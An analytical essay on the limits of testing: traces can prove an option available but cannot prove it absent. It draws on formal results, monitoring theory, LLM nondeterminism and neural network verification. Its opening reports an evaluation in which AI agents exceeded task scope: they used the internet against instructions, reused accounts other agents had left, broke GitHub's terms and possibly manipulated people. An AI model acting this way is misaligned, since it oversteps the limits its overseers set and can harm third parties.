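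The traces do not refute the corresponding claim about the models as their developers sell them. AISI notes that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, and a filter might have blocked all 19 actions. If a filter only removes traces, a violation with the filter on is also a violation by the unfiltered system, but the reverse may not hold. A real filter might also lead to new traces, because an agent that finds one action blocked might try another that it would not otherwise have attempted. The inference from the filtered system to the unfiltered one therefore needs checking too.

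The remaining 44 runs used the other five models. AISI attributes none of the 19 actions to them, but this doesn't show that those models cannot behave this way. AISI says it cannot yet tell how often the behaviour occurs elsewhere. Even for the tested configurations, 10 in 122 is a doubtful estimate of a failure rate, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

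Whether the agents broke a rule depends on which rule. AISI says it had not specifically told the agents not to use the open internet in this way or not to manipulate people. The Mythos 5 traces therefore refute the claim that the model stays within the intended scope of a task, but they may not refute the claim that it obeys explicit instructions. Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, reports OpenAI's statement that both of the GPT-5.6 Sol agent's actions used the internet in ways that the prompt forbade. If that is right, those actions also refute the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol obeys explicit instructions. GitHub, the code-sharing platform where some of the agents' activity took place, confirmed that this activity included violations of its terms of service, which apply regardless of the prompt.

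In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. Even if the rule made an exception for tasks that seem impossible, the exception would not excuse all the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

AISI is also uncertain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world and how far they believed they were in a fictional test. A prohibition on the actions themselves applies whatever the agents believed. But because of this uncertainty, the 19 actions have so far not refuted the claim that a model never knowingly deceives a real person.

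## Why observed traces can confirm an open option but never refute it

The shop's logs can prove that the refund option is open but never that it is missing. Torabi Dashti and Basin built a general theory on this difference, and its main proofs are only a few lines long.

### Systems, requirements and observations

The theory first orders systems by what they can do. S ≤ S′ means that system S′ shows all the behaviours of system S. The behaviours of the shop's assistant are its traces, so here S ≤ S′ means that every trace in S is also in S′. If the shop connects a new tool and the assistant can still do everything it did before, the new version is at least as high in the order. At the top is an imaginary system that shows every possible behaviour, which Torabi Dashti and Basin call the chaos system and which is used only to reason about what testers cannot know. At the bottom is an empty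 system that shows no behaviours.

A requirement is the set of all systems that meet it. "The assistant can refund" is therefore the set of all assistants with at least one refund among their traces. A requirement R is an availability requirement if

whenever S is in R and S ≤ S′, S′ is in R as well,

and it is a prohibition if

whenever S′ is in R and S ≤ S′, S is in R as well.

The results Torabi Dashti and Basin prove about "obligations" hold for availability requirements. A requirement is trivial, with nothing to test, if every system meets it or no system does.

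An observation is whatever the tester has seen, such as a folder of logs. The only assumption about observations is that if S ≤ S′, then any observation possible on S is also possible on S′. This is reasonable because S′ can do everything that S did while the tester was watching. After making an observation t, the tester knows only that the system belongs to C(t), the set of systems that could have yielded t.

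A requirement R is *refutable* if

for every system S outside R, there is an observation t of S such that no system in C(t) is in R.

It is *verifiable* if

for every system S in R, there is an observation t of S such that every system in C(t) is in R.

For example, suppose only two conversations are possible: r, in which the assistant gives a refund, and d, in which it declines. The four possible systems are then the empty one, {r}, {d} and {r, d}. The requirement "can refund" consists of {r} and {r, d}, and "never refunds" consists of {d} and the empty system.

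| Logs the tester has | Candidates C(t) | "Can refund" | "Never refunds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only r | {r} and {r, d} | Proved | Refuted |
| Only d | {d} and {r, d} | Undecided | Undecided |
| Both r and d | {r, d} | Proved | Refuted |

Even if the tester observes d ten thousand times, the candidates are still {d} and {r, d}. The system {r, d}, the chaos system of this small world, is a candidate in every row.

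### The proof

Let R be an availability requirement that at least one system meets. No observation of any system can refute it, for the following reasons.

1. Some system meets R. The chaos system shows all the behaviours of that system, and adding behaviours cannot break an availability requirement, so the chaos system meets R too.
2. Let t be any observation of any system S. The chaos system shows all the behaviours of S, so it could also have yielded t.
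3. C(t) therefore always contains a system that meets R, and t does not refute R.

The proof does not depend on the chaos system, which a tester could sensibly rule out because nobody believes the shop's assistant can do everything. Consider instead a second assistant that is identical to the shop's except for one additional possible conversation, in which it refunds 20 dollars. This assistant meets the requirement and could have produced every log in the tester's folder. To exclude it, the tester needs information that is not in the logs, such as the fact that nobody has connected the assistant to the payment system.

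Torabi Dashti and Basin also prove, more generally, that every refutable requirement is a prohibition. Suppose R is refutable, S′ meets R, and S is S′ with some behaviours removed. If S broke R, there would be an observation of S that no system meeting R could yield. But S′ meets R and can do everything S can do, so it could yield that observation, which is a contradiction. S therefore meets R. This shows that removing behaviours never breaks a refutable requirement, and a prohibition is defined as a requirement with that property.

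The converse holds if the tester can observe everything a system does, however long that takes, because any system that breaks a prohibition then produces a counterexample the tester can see. Finite logs can refute only some prohibitions. They can't refute the earlier rule that the assistant must eventually reply, because a reply could still come after the log ends.

The reverse argument shows that testers cannot verify a prohibition. Suppose at least one system breaks a prohibition P. The chaos system has all of that system's behaviours, so it breaks P too. Since the chaos system could have produced any observation, no observation proves that a system keeps P. This is why a thousand clean conversations do not prove that the assistant keeps its address rule.

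No non-trivial requirement is both refutable and verifiable. If any system met such a requirement, the chaos system, which allows every behaviour, would meet it too, because adding behaviours to a system cannot make it fail a verifiable requirement. Every other system would then also meet it, because we can obtain any system by removing behaviours from the chaos system, and removing behaviours cannot make a system fail a refutable requirement. Popper reached a similar conclusion about universal and existential statements, though his reason was that nobody can search the whole world.

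### Requirements that mix the two kinds

Some requirements belong to neither kind. Suppose the shop combines its refund option and its ceiling into one requirement, that the assistant can refund and never refunds more than 50 dollars. If an assistant refunds 80 dollars, testers can prove from the log that it broke the requirement. An assistant that cannot refund at all also breaks it, but testers cannot prove that from any log. The requirement as a whole is therefore not refutable, even though testers can catch some of the assistants that break it.

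Torabi Dashti and Basin treat such a requirement as a lower and an upper bound on what the system does. The lower bound contains the behaviours the system must be able to show, and the upper bound excludes those it must not show. A tester can observe a forbidden behaviour if the system has one, but can't observe that a required behaviour is missing, because a tester sees only behaviours the system has.

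For some requirements, testing cannot catch any violator. One example is a simplified form of *k-anonymity*, a privacy standard that makes each person's record look the same as some other people's. At least two different inputs must be able to produce each output the system gives, so that nobody can work out the input from the output. A tester who sees input 7 lead to output 3 has no proof of a violation, because another input may also lead to output 3. The chaos system, which allows every behaviour, meets this requirement, so no observation of any system can refute it. But it is not an availability requirement, because a new behaviour can break it by introducing an output that only one input produces.

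### Even after infinitely many tests

Dijkstra distrusted tests because there are too many cases to try. A small enough program may avoid this problem. For example, a circuit that multiplies only whole numbers from 0 to 3 has 16 possible multiplications, and a tester can quickly try them all.

If all 16 answers are right, the tester has covered every input but may not have seen every behaviour. The circuit could have a loose contact that occasionally makes it answer 8 to "3 times 3". Trying each multiplication a million times doesn't rule this out, and according to Torabi Dashti and Basin, neither would an infinite number of tests. Even if the tester has seen everything the circuit can do, the answers alone can't establish that it has no other behaviour.

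The same is true of the refund. Suppose customers could ask for a refund only by pressing a button, and the tester pressed it forever and was always refused. The record would still be consistent with an assistant that can grant a refund but never does. For many purposes, that possibility doesn't matter. After a million refusals, a person could reasonably bet against a refund, but that bet assumes an open option would have shown up by then, and the logs don't establish that.

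The theorem holds whether the tester chooses the inputs or only watches customers use the system. Choosing inputs well can make a refund much more likely to turn up, which is a good reason for a shop owner to hire a skilled tester. But if no refund turns up, the skilled tester's logs don't prove that refunds are impossible any more than the customers' logs do.

### One shake of a magic 8-ball

Torabi Dashti and Basin sharpen Dijkstra's remark by replacing "bugs" with "behaviors". In their version, testing can show that behaviours are present but never that they are absent, "even if an infinite number of tests were allowed". Dijkstra's original wording is right when the bug is a forbidden behaviour, such as a leaked address. If the bug is the lack of a required behaviour, testing can show that the bug is absent but never that it is present.

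Their example of the second case is a magic 8-ball, a toy that answers a question with one of several messages when shaken. Suppose the requirement is that the ball must be able to answer "ask again later". If that message appears on the first shake, the test has proved that the ball meets the requirement, even if the message doesn't appear in the next thousand shakes. If the message had not appeared in any of those shakes, including the first, the test would not have shown whether the ball meets the requirement.

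They use the example to show that testing can prove some requirements, contrary to a common belief among software testers that it can only find faults. Every observation proves at least one availability requirement, which is that the system can produce that observation. For example, a log in which the assistant declines a refund proves that it can decline one. Nobody may have needed that proof, and it covers only the requirement in question, so an 8-ball that has passed its test may still have a leak.

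The belief probably survives because so much testing looks for forbidden behaviour. *Fuzz testing* feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for generic faults, such as access to memory that the program should not touch. Torabi Dashti and Basin point out that fuzz testing can hardly reveal that the developers forgot to build a feature. Reading the source code does not change this if the fuzzing tool uses the code only to choose inputs, because somebody still has to work out from the code what the program cannot do.

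A judge's mistake can make an open option look confirmed when it isn't. Suppose the assistant writes "I have refunded 20 dollars to your card", but no money moves. A judge who reads only the chat will record a refund and declare the requirement met. One such error is enough to produce a false proof, just as one false alarm can wrongly refute a prohibition. The error is easy to catch here, because the shop needs only one good witness and can check it against its bank statement.

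### When a witness takes forever

A log with a refund is a witness even if the tester stopped watching before the conversation ended, because nothing later can remove the refund. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls such a beginning of a run definitive and gives a computer-checked proof that it remains so however the run continues.

Some options can't be confirmed by any finite trace. Suppose the shop wants the assistant to be able to hold a conversation without ever asking for the customer's name. This is an availability requirement, because one such conversation is enough to meet it. But if the conversation can go on indefinitely, no finite part of it is a witness, since the assistant may ask for the name in the next message. Aceto and colleagues call a property a *co-safety* property if every run that has it has a finite beginning that proves it.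 "The assistant gives a refund" is a co-safety property, but "the assistant never asks for a name" is not. Closing every chat after an hour solves this problem too, because a complete chat can then be a witness.

In practice, therefore, testers cannot always verify that an option is available, even though they could verify every availability requirement in a theory that lets them observe infinite behaviour. The refund option, like most options a shop would care about, is an act that happens at a definite moment.

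### A monitor that watches one run

Many monitors observe only a single run of a system. *Monitorability for the Hennessy-Milner Logic with Recursion* (Francalanza, Aceto and Ingolfsdottir, 2017) examines which claims about a system such a monitor can settle. It uses a *branching-time* logic, whose formulas describe both what a system does and what it could do at each point. One simple formula describes the systems that can perform a given action, and another describes the systems that cannot.

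A monitor that observes a refund can accept the claim that the assistant can refund and reject the claim that it cannot. If the monitor observes no refund, it can reach neither verdict. Francalanza and colleagues identified a part of the logic that monitors can handle and proved that every claim monitors can handle can be written in it. For example, a monitor can detect every violation of "no conversation begins with a refund" but no violation of "a conversation can begin with a refund".

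They also proved that, for every branching-time claim that monitors can handle, a monitor that can only accept or one that can only reject is enough. If a monitor could accept an assistant after one conversation and reject it after another, an assistant that could produce both conversations would get both verdicts, and one of them would be wrong. This is the monitoring counterpart of the result that no non-trivial requirement is both refutable and verifiable.

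Monitors can still give both verdicts on some claims about a single run. Once a chat has closed, for example, a monitor can report whether it included a refund. *Adventures in Monitorability* (2019) explains that claims about a run differ from claims about the system in what an observation rules out. Seeing one action rules out every other action at that point in the run, but it does not rule out that the system could have acted differently. If a log shows the assistant apologizing, then the assistant did not offer a refund at that moment, but it may still have been able to.

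### What several runs add

Collecting runs helps with claims that combine two possibilities. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) gives the example of a server that must not be able both to receive a query and to close the connection as its first action. Neither a run that begins with a query nor one that begins by closing breaks this rule on its own. Together they refute it, because each run is a witness for one option and the rule forbids having both. The paper also gives a method for working out how many runs a monitor needs from the way a rule is written.

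More runs do not help a monitor detect violations of a rule that requires an option. Achilleos and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose a monitor could detect every system that lacks a certain action, without ever rejecting a system that has it. For any system that lacks the action, some set of its runs would lead the monitor to reject it. If we add the missing action to that system as an extra choice at the start, the new system can still produce all those runs, so the monitor would reject it too, even though it has the action.

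The proof still works if the monitor knows that the action is deterministic. In this framework, that means performing the action from a given state always leads to equivalent states. It does not mean that the action is available.

For some rules, even the complete set of traces cannot show whether an assistant keeps the rule. Suppose a rule requires that only one remedy, either a refund or a replacement, remain open once the assistant has read a complaint. A tester sends the same complaint twice and receives a refund the first time and a replacement the second. The assistant may have kept both remedies open until it wrote each reply, which breaks the rule, or it may have silently settled on one while reading each complaint, which keeps the rule. Both kinds of assistant can produce the same conversations, so a tester who had every possible log could not tell them apart.

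Achilleos and colleagues establish the general point with two systems that have identical traces, though only one system breaks the rule. Knowing that an action is deterministic helps here, unlike in the case of a missing option. If reading the same complaint always left the assistant in the same internal state, the two logs would prove that both remedies were open in that state, and the rule would be refuted. The monitors in their paper are also passive, so they cannot steer the system towards something new, and a hundred runs may all show the same behaviour.

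### But testers report missing features every day

Software testers file reports of missing features that turn out to be correct, which seems to contradict the claim that availability requirements are irrefutable. Torabi Dashti and Basin give the example of a program that must return a client's phone number when a user enters the client's identification number. A tester enters an identification number, gets the wrong phone number or a crash, and reports that the program fails the requirement.

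In this example, the tester tacitly assumes that the program always gives some output, counting a crash as one, and that it never gives two different outputs for the same input. Under these assumptions, seeing the wrong phone number rules out the right one. Without them, the right number could appear the next time somebody asks, and the report would go beyond the evidence. These assumptions are often true of ordinary software, so the reports are usually correct. But the tester did not learn them from the test, and no black-box test could have established that the program never gives a second answer, because that is itself a prohibition.

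## Assumptions under which a missing option can be proved

The tester who reported a missing phone number relied on knowledge that did not come from the test. Torabi Dashti and Basin represent such knowledge as an *assumption* A, which, like a requirement, is a set of systems. The tester takes for granted that the system under test belongs to A. After an observation t, the only candidates left are the systems in C(t) that are also in A. A requirement R is refutable under A if

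for every system S in A but outside R, there is an observation t of S such that no system in both C(t) and A is in R.

In the small world with only two conversations, r with a refund and d without one, a tester who saw only d was left with the candidates {d} and {r, d}. If the tester also knows that exactly one of the two conversations is possible, that rules out {r, d}, so seeing d once proves that the refund option is missing.

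### Refuting a prohibition in disguise

Under this assumption, "can refund" has become equivalent to "never declines", which is a prohibition. Torabi Dashti and Basin prove that this always happens. Suppose R is refutable under A. Take every system that meets both A and R, add every system that can be obtained from one of these by removing behaviours, and call the resulting set P. By construction, removing behaviours can never break P, so P is a prohibition. For any system S in A, breaking P and breaking R amount to the same thing:

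1. If S meets R, then S meets both A and R, so it belongs to P.
2. If S breaks R, some observation t of S rules out every system in A that meets R. If S belonged to P, a system meeting both A and R would show all of S's behaviours and could also have yielded t, which is a contradiction. So S breaks P.

Under this assumption, declining is itself forbidden, so testers still catch only forbidden behaviour. The proof is only as reliable as the assumption.

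Tests cannot establish the assumption that the system belongs to A. If an observation proved it, the chaos system would also have to be in A, because it shows every behaviour and could have produced the same observation. The chaos system also meets every availability requirement that any system meets, so it would remain a candidate whatever else the tester saw. An assumption that helps to prove an option missing must therefore exclude the chaos system, so it has to be justified by something other than tests.

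### The coffee machine and the slot machine

Torabi Dashti and Basin compare the requirement that a coffee machine output coffee after somebody inserts a coin with the requirement that a slot machine output a winning combination. Both are availability requirements, but most people would report the coffee machine as broken if one coin produced no coffee, while nobody would report the slot machine after one losing spin.

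People expect a coffee machine to do the same thing every time, so they tacitly add a rule that pouring coffee is the only thing it may do. One missing coffee refutes that rule. The same kind of rule would be absurd for the slot machine because it would forbid losing spins, so even a very long losing streak cannot refute the slot machine's requirement.

### Determinism and an answer to every input

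The tester who reported the wrong phone number assumed that the program is *deterministic*, meaning that it never gives different answers to the same input. This is a prohibition, so no number of identical answers proves it. Torabi Dashti and Basin conclude that testers should either justify determinism by other means, such as analysing the program, or state the untested assumption alongside their results. Analysis can be difficult when several processes run at once, because the outcome may depend on the scheduler, which decides which process runs next, and testers often cannot inspect it.

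"The same input" has to include everything that affects the output. A deterministic coffee machine gives no coffee when it has no beans, so getting no coffee proves only that the machine cannot make it in its present condition.

To prove that an option is missing, the tester must assume both that the program is deterministic and that it responds to every input. A deterministic program might answer one question and run forever on another. It lacks the required answer to the second, but the tester never sees a wrong answer that would rule out the right one. An operator can guarantee a response with a timer that returns "no answer" after 60 seconds. However, the timer can undermine determinism, because a program that needs about a minute will sometimes finish in time and sometimes not.

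Under these two assumptions, a tester can determine what the system does with one input, but checking the refund rule requires knowing whether any conversation contains a refund. A deterministic assistant that declines "please refund my cup" may agree once the customer adds an order number, so the tester has to try every input or have a reason why fewer are enough.

### Enough repetitions

Testers sometimes use the *complete testing assumption* for systems that can respond differently to the same inputs. *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021) adopts a version in which the tester knows a number k such that the system will show every possible response to a sequence of inputs if the sequence is run at least k times. If k is 10,000 for the slot machine, then 10,000 losing spins prove that it cannot produce a win. A tester who knows only that some k exists cannot prove this,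 because the next spin could always be the winning one.

Torabi Dashti and Basin suggest that a fair random mechanism, such as a coin toss, can justify the assumption. A fair coin does not strictly satisfy it for any k, since the chance of k tails in a row is 1 in 2^k. For 20 tosses that is about one in a million, which many people would treat as zero, but they can do so only because they know how often heads should come up. The slot machine's manufacturer knows the odds and can propose a sensible k, but a player who has seen only losing spins cannot.

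### A limit on memory

Customers can hold conversations of any length, so a tester could never finish trying every input. Testing can still finish if the system has limited memory. Suppose the assistant is a *finite-state machine*, which means it is always in one of m internal states, and its state and the next input together determine its output and its next state.

In a shortest sequence of inputs that leads to a refund, the machine is never in the same state at two points where it receives an input. If it were, the tester could cut out everything between those points and still get the refund. The sequence therefore has at most as many inputs as the machine has states. Suppose a tester knows that the machine has at most five states, can choose among four inputs at each step, and can restart the machine before each test. There are 4 to the power 5, or 1,024, sequences of five inputs. If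 none of them produces a refund, no sequence of any length will.

Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, described a more economical procedure, now called the W-method, for cases where the tester has a model to compare with. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, state it for a known specification and a black-box system. Each test joins three pieces:

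1. a sequence that takes the specification to one of its states,
2. up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs, and
3. a sequence from a set chosen so that any two states of the specification respond differently to at least one of them.

If the system is deterministic, has at most k more states than the specification, and passes all the tests, it behaves like the specification on every possible input. If the specification contains no refund, the system cannot give one either.

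Kocsis and colleagues give the example of a four-state machine that reads the letters a and b and accepts a sequence if its second-to-last letter is a. The empty sequence, a, aa and ab reach the four states, and the empty sequence and a are enough to distinguish them. With k = 0, joining the pieces gives 14 different tests, which are enough to establish whether the machine accepts each of infinitely many sequences. For a process-control module with five states and four inputs, Chow worked out the tests by hand and needed 48 sequences with an average length of three.

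Both calculations depend on the bound. Chow left the estimate of the maximum number of states to "human judgment". Vaandrager and Melse (2024) write in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that a tester of a black box typically has no sensible way to justify a small bound, because each additional true-or-false variable in a program can double the number of states. Without any such assumption, no finite set of tests is enough, because the system may follow the specification for the length of the longest test and then do something else.

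A generous bound on the number of extra states soon requires too many tests to run. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) notes that the number of tests grows with the number of inputs raised to the power of the number of extra states plus one. With four inputs, allowing for ten extra states instead of none multiplies the number of tests by about a million.

Vaandrager and Melse assume instead that every state is within a few inputs of one the tester already knows how to reach. They prove that the W-method and several of its relatives remain complete under this assumption, even though it allows systems with far more states. I think a developer could more plausibly justify this assumption than one about the total number of states, since many bugs are close to the normal paths. The assumption would still fail for an assistant that refunds only after a customer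 types twelve particular order numbers in a row.

### Proof from the inside

Anyone who can read the program does not have to guess its states. Suppose five states control the shop's assistant, which starts in Greeting.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Greeting | Complaint, Closed |
| Complaint | Greeting, Closed |
| Closed | None |
| Approved | Refunded |
| Refunded | Approved, Closed |

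The programmer forgot to add a step from Complaint to Approved. This is easy to overlook, because there is a step that leads to Refunded. A *model checker*, a program that works out everything a model of a system can do, will find the mistake. It starts a list with Greeting and adds the states that can follow it, Complaint and Closed. Complaint leads only to Greeting and Closed, which are already on the list, and Closed leads nowhere. The search ends without adding Refunded to the list, which proves that no conversation leads to a refund.

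An *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false, can replace the list. One example is "the assistant is in neither Approved nor Refunded". This is true in Greeting, the starting state, and no step from Greeting, Complaint or Closed leads to Approved or Refunded. It therefore stays true throughout every conversation, so no conversation can lead to a refund. For a program with billions of states, a short invariant may be much easier to check than a list.

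*Proving What's Possible* (2026), a Computer Things newsletter post on formal methods, explains that the modelling languages Alloy and TLA+ have no built-in way to ask whether something is possible. Users instead ask the checker to confirm that it never happens. Any counterexample the checker finds is a witness for the option, and if the checker confirms the claim, the option is missing.

The post recommends this as a check on other results. Suppose the shop uses the model checker to verify that the assistant sends a receipt after every refund. The five-state assistant passes because it never gives a refund.

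All these proofs are about the table. Somebody still has to make sure that the running program follows it.

### Why it helps to overestimate

Listing S exactly is often infeasible, so many analysis tools compute a set M that contains every trace in S and possibly others. If no trace in M contains a refund, then no trace in S does. If a trace in M does contain a refund, that trace may not be in S, so the analysis does not settle whether the real system can give one. A folder of logs may instead be missing traces that are in S, so finding no refund there does not prove that the system cannot give one.

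For example, suppose a program takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs x + (1 − x), which is always 1. A tool that tracks only ranges computes that x and 1 − x each lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This proves that the program never outputs 3, but it does not exclude 1.8. If the tool analyses x from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 separately, it gets a range of 0.5 to 1.5 for each half, which excludes 1.8. Finer splitting gives tighter ranges but takes more computation, especially when there are many inputs to split.

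### Temperature zero

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The temperature setting controls how randomly it picks the next token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token it rates most probable. A tester might therefore expect a model at temperature zero to be deterministic, in which case one refusal would prove that it never complies with that prompt.

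The expectation is wrong for most models that people use over the internet. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described an experiment in which Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City". A tester who stopped after ten completions would probably have concluded that the model never writes "New York City" at that point.

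The cause is other people's traffic, which affects how many requests the server processes in each batch. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round their results, a different order can give a slightly different sum, and occasionally this changes which token has the highest score. The prompt is therefore only part of the input, and the tester doesn't see or control the rest.

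The researchers then replaced the relevant routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running models. SGLang also lets users fix the seed of the random choices, so that answers are repeatable at higher temperatures too.

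An operator can therefore make a model deterministic and guarantee that it is, based on how the routines work. A thousand identical completions would support the guarantee but would not prove it to a customer. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator changes the hardware or software, since either change can alter the results.

### More prompts than anyone can try

Even a perfectly deterministic model gives a tester only one answer per prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens is

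100,000 to the power 20 = 10 to the power 100.

A tester who had tried a trillion 20-token prompts a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10 to the power 30 of them. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but the tester cannot skip them without assuming that gibberish never makes an option available. Many real prompts are also much longer than 20 tokens.

A bound on memory does not help either, because it is too large. If a model's memory is limited to its context window, the text it can take into account, then it has finitely many states, but a window of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^500,000 of them.

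### What neural network verifiers can prove

The remaining way to prove absence is to analyze the system's internals. Neural network verifiers typically take a set of inputs, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photo, and compute a region that contains every output the network could give for them, and possibly others. If the region contains no forbidden output, no input in the set can lead to one.

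These tools are entered in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks, and its organizers still call neural network verification "an open problem" (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

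The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it accounted for only 18 of the problems. Another set of problems used vision transformers, which share their basic design with most language models, but these had at most 76,000 parameters. A sentence classifier had about 4,000, and its input was 30 numbers instead of raw text. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, about three million times as many as those vision transformers.

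Besides size, the range of inputs a claim covers is an obstacle. A claim about images close to one photo covers a small region of inputs with a fixed format, whereas "no prompt leads to a refund" covers texts of every length.

The competition's scoring reflects that a counterexample is much easier to check than a proof. A correct proof and a correct counterexample each earn 10 points, and a wrong verdict loses 150. Usually nobody knows the right answers in advance, so if two tools give different verdicts, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that the organizers can run. A mistaken proof may go unnoticed if no other tool finds such an input. One entrant, SobolBox, looks for violations by sampling and sometimes reports a property as proved because the outputs it found stayed within limits. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

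Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while a running network rounds its calculations. A proof may therefore not hold for the actual network when an output is extremely close to the limit.

For some options, the shop can prove that the option is missing without analysing the model. It assumes that the model could write any text, which amounts to replacing the model with the chaos system. If the surrounding program never passes a payment instruction to the bank, even this imaginary assistant cannot issue a refund, so the real one can't either. The proof has to cover every route by which money could move, including a web browser if the assistant has one. This method does not work for acts that consist only of text. An assistant that could write anything could write a birthday poem in Welsh, so the assumption doesn't settle whether the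 real one can.

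## Options that must be open in every case, and tests for needless refusal

Suppose a shop's assistant gives refunds only to customers who write in verse. The shop probably wanted a refund to be open to any customer who reports a damaged item and gives a valid order number. Most permissions in practice are rules of this kind, where option X must be open in every situation of kind T. The requirement that a system satisfy such a rule is a *conditional availability requirement*. A finite set of traces generally can't prove or refute it, so people who test AI models for needless refusals have to measure something else.

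### A permission with a trigger

Solhaug and Stølen give this form an exact meaning in Deontic STAIRS, their notation for policies. A rule has a trigger, which describes when it applies, and a body, which describes the act. One of their rules lets users retrieve documents once the application has confirmed their login, and another forbids it after a failed login. They call the first rule a permission, but they define it by what the system can do, so in the terms used here it is a conditional availability requirement. Writing T for the trigger and X for the act, a system S meets it if

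for every trace h in S in which T occurs, there is a trace h′ in S that begins as h does, up to a point where T has occurred, and then contains X.

Suppose the shop's assistant has only three traces, h1, h2 and h3. The first two begin with the same messages, in which a customer reports a broken cup and gives a valid order number. The assistant then refunds the customer in h1 and declines to in h2. In h3, a customer asks about opening hours and leaves. In a tree of these traces, h1 and h2 share a path that splits after the complaint, and h3 is a separate branch.

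Solhaug and Stølen use a tree of this shape to compare three kinds of rule. "May refund" requires a refund on at least one of the two branches after the complaint, "must refund" requires a refund on each branch, and "must not refund" requires that neither branch has one. Trace h3 never triggers the rules, so it satisfies all of them. The table also shows what happens if the assistant lacks some of the traces.

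| After a valid complaint | h1, h2 and h3 | h1 and h3 | h2 and h3 | Only h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May refund | Met | Met | Broken | Met |
| Must refund | Broken | Met | Broken | Met |
| Must not refund | Broken | Broken | Met | Met |

In the last column, nobody can make a valid complaint, so the assistant satisfies both the permission to refund and the ban on refunds. A shop should therefore require both that valid complaints can reach the assistant and that it can give a refund when they do.

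The definition also applies only at the moment when the trigger is complete. Suppose the assistant could have refunded the customer right after the complaint but instead asked three questions, after which a refund was no longer possible. The assistant still meets the rule. A shop that wants the refund to remain possible for the rest of the conversation needs a stronger requirement.

### Neither provable nor refutable

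In the "may refund" row, an assistant with only h3 meets the rule. If it gains h2, it breaks the rule, and if it then gains h1, it meets the rule again. The rule is therefore neither a prohibition nor an availability requirement, so it is neither refutable nor verifiable.

Logs cannot expose any violator of this requirement, though they could expose some violators of the earlier one, which combined the refund option with a 50-dollar ceiling. No matter how many valid complaints the assistant has declined, the same logs could have come from an assistant that can also grant a refund after every one.

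Successes don't prove that an option is open in every case either, unless the possible situations form a short, fixed list. Suppose a tester has logs of refunds after 500 different valid complaints, none of them about a teapot. An assistant that always refuses refunds for broken teapots could have produced the same logs. But if customers can complain only by choosing one of twelve kinds of damage from a menu, and nothing else can vary beforehand, one refund for each kind proves that the option is open in every case.

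The simplified k-anonymity requirement, under which at least two inputs must be able to produce every output, has the same "for all, some" form. Torabi Dashti and Basin build up a system one behaviour at a time to show how it behaves:

1. Input 0 can give output 0. Only one input gives this output, so the system breaks the requirement.
2. Input 1 can also give output 0. Now two inputs do, so the system meets it.
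3. Input 2 can give output 1. The system breaks it again.
4. Input 3 can also give output 1. The system meets it again.

k-anonymity requires each output to come from at least k inputs, and a system can switch between meeting and breaking it forever as it gains behaviours. A prohibition can change only once, from met to broken, and an availability requirement only once, from broken to met. A combination of the two can change at most once in each direction, so k-anonymity isn't such a combination. Logs can't show that a system violates k-anonymity. They also can't prove that a system meets it, because a further output might come from only one input.

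### "Always possibly"

People who can see inside a system can sometimes prove what testers cannot. *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) gives a method for proving claims of the form "always possibly P", which means that at every point of every run, the system can continue in a way that eventually makes P true. Such a claim is stronger than the rule in Deontic STAIRS, because the option must still be open after the assistant's three questions.

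TLA, the logic Leslie Lamport devised and the basis of the modelling language TLA+, is a *linear-time* logic. Its formulas are true or false of one run at a time, and a system satisfies a formula if all its runs do. No such formula can express "always possibly" for systems in general. Suppose an assistant can either apologize or issue a refund in each message. A refund is always possible, even in the run where the assistant apologizes forever. A formula that expressed this would have to be true of every run, including that one. If we then removed all the other runs, the system would still satisfy the formula, but a refund would no longer be possible, so the formula can't have expressed "a refund is always possible".

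Lamport's solution is to write a separate formula for each system. If Π is the specification of the system, a run σ satisfies the formula if

whenever σ is a run of Π, every finite beginning ρ of σ has a continuation τ such that ρ followed by τ is a run of Π and P holds at some point in τ.

The formula mentions Π, so the assistant that can only apologize gets a different formula from the original one, and fails it.

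Lamport's example is a system with two numbers, x and y, that both start at 0. Each step changes x by one in either direction or, if x is 0, changes y by one in either direction. To prove that y can always reach 17, Lamport considers only the steps that move x towards 0 and then, once x is 0, move y towards 17. From x = 3 and y = 20, this takes six steps. The proof works because the system could start taking these steps at any point. It never has to, though, and may keep increasing x forever.

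### Is a possibility worth requiring?

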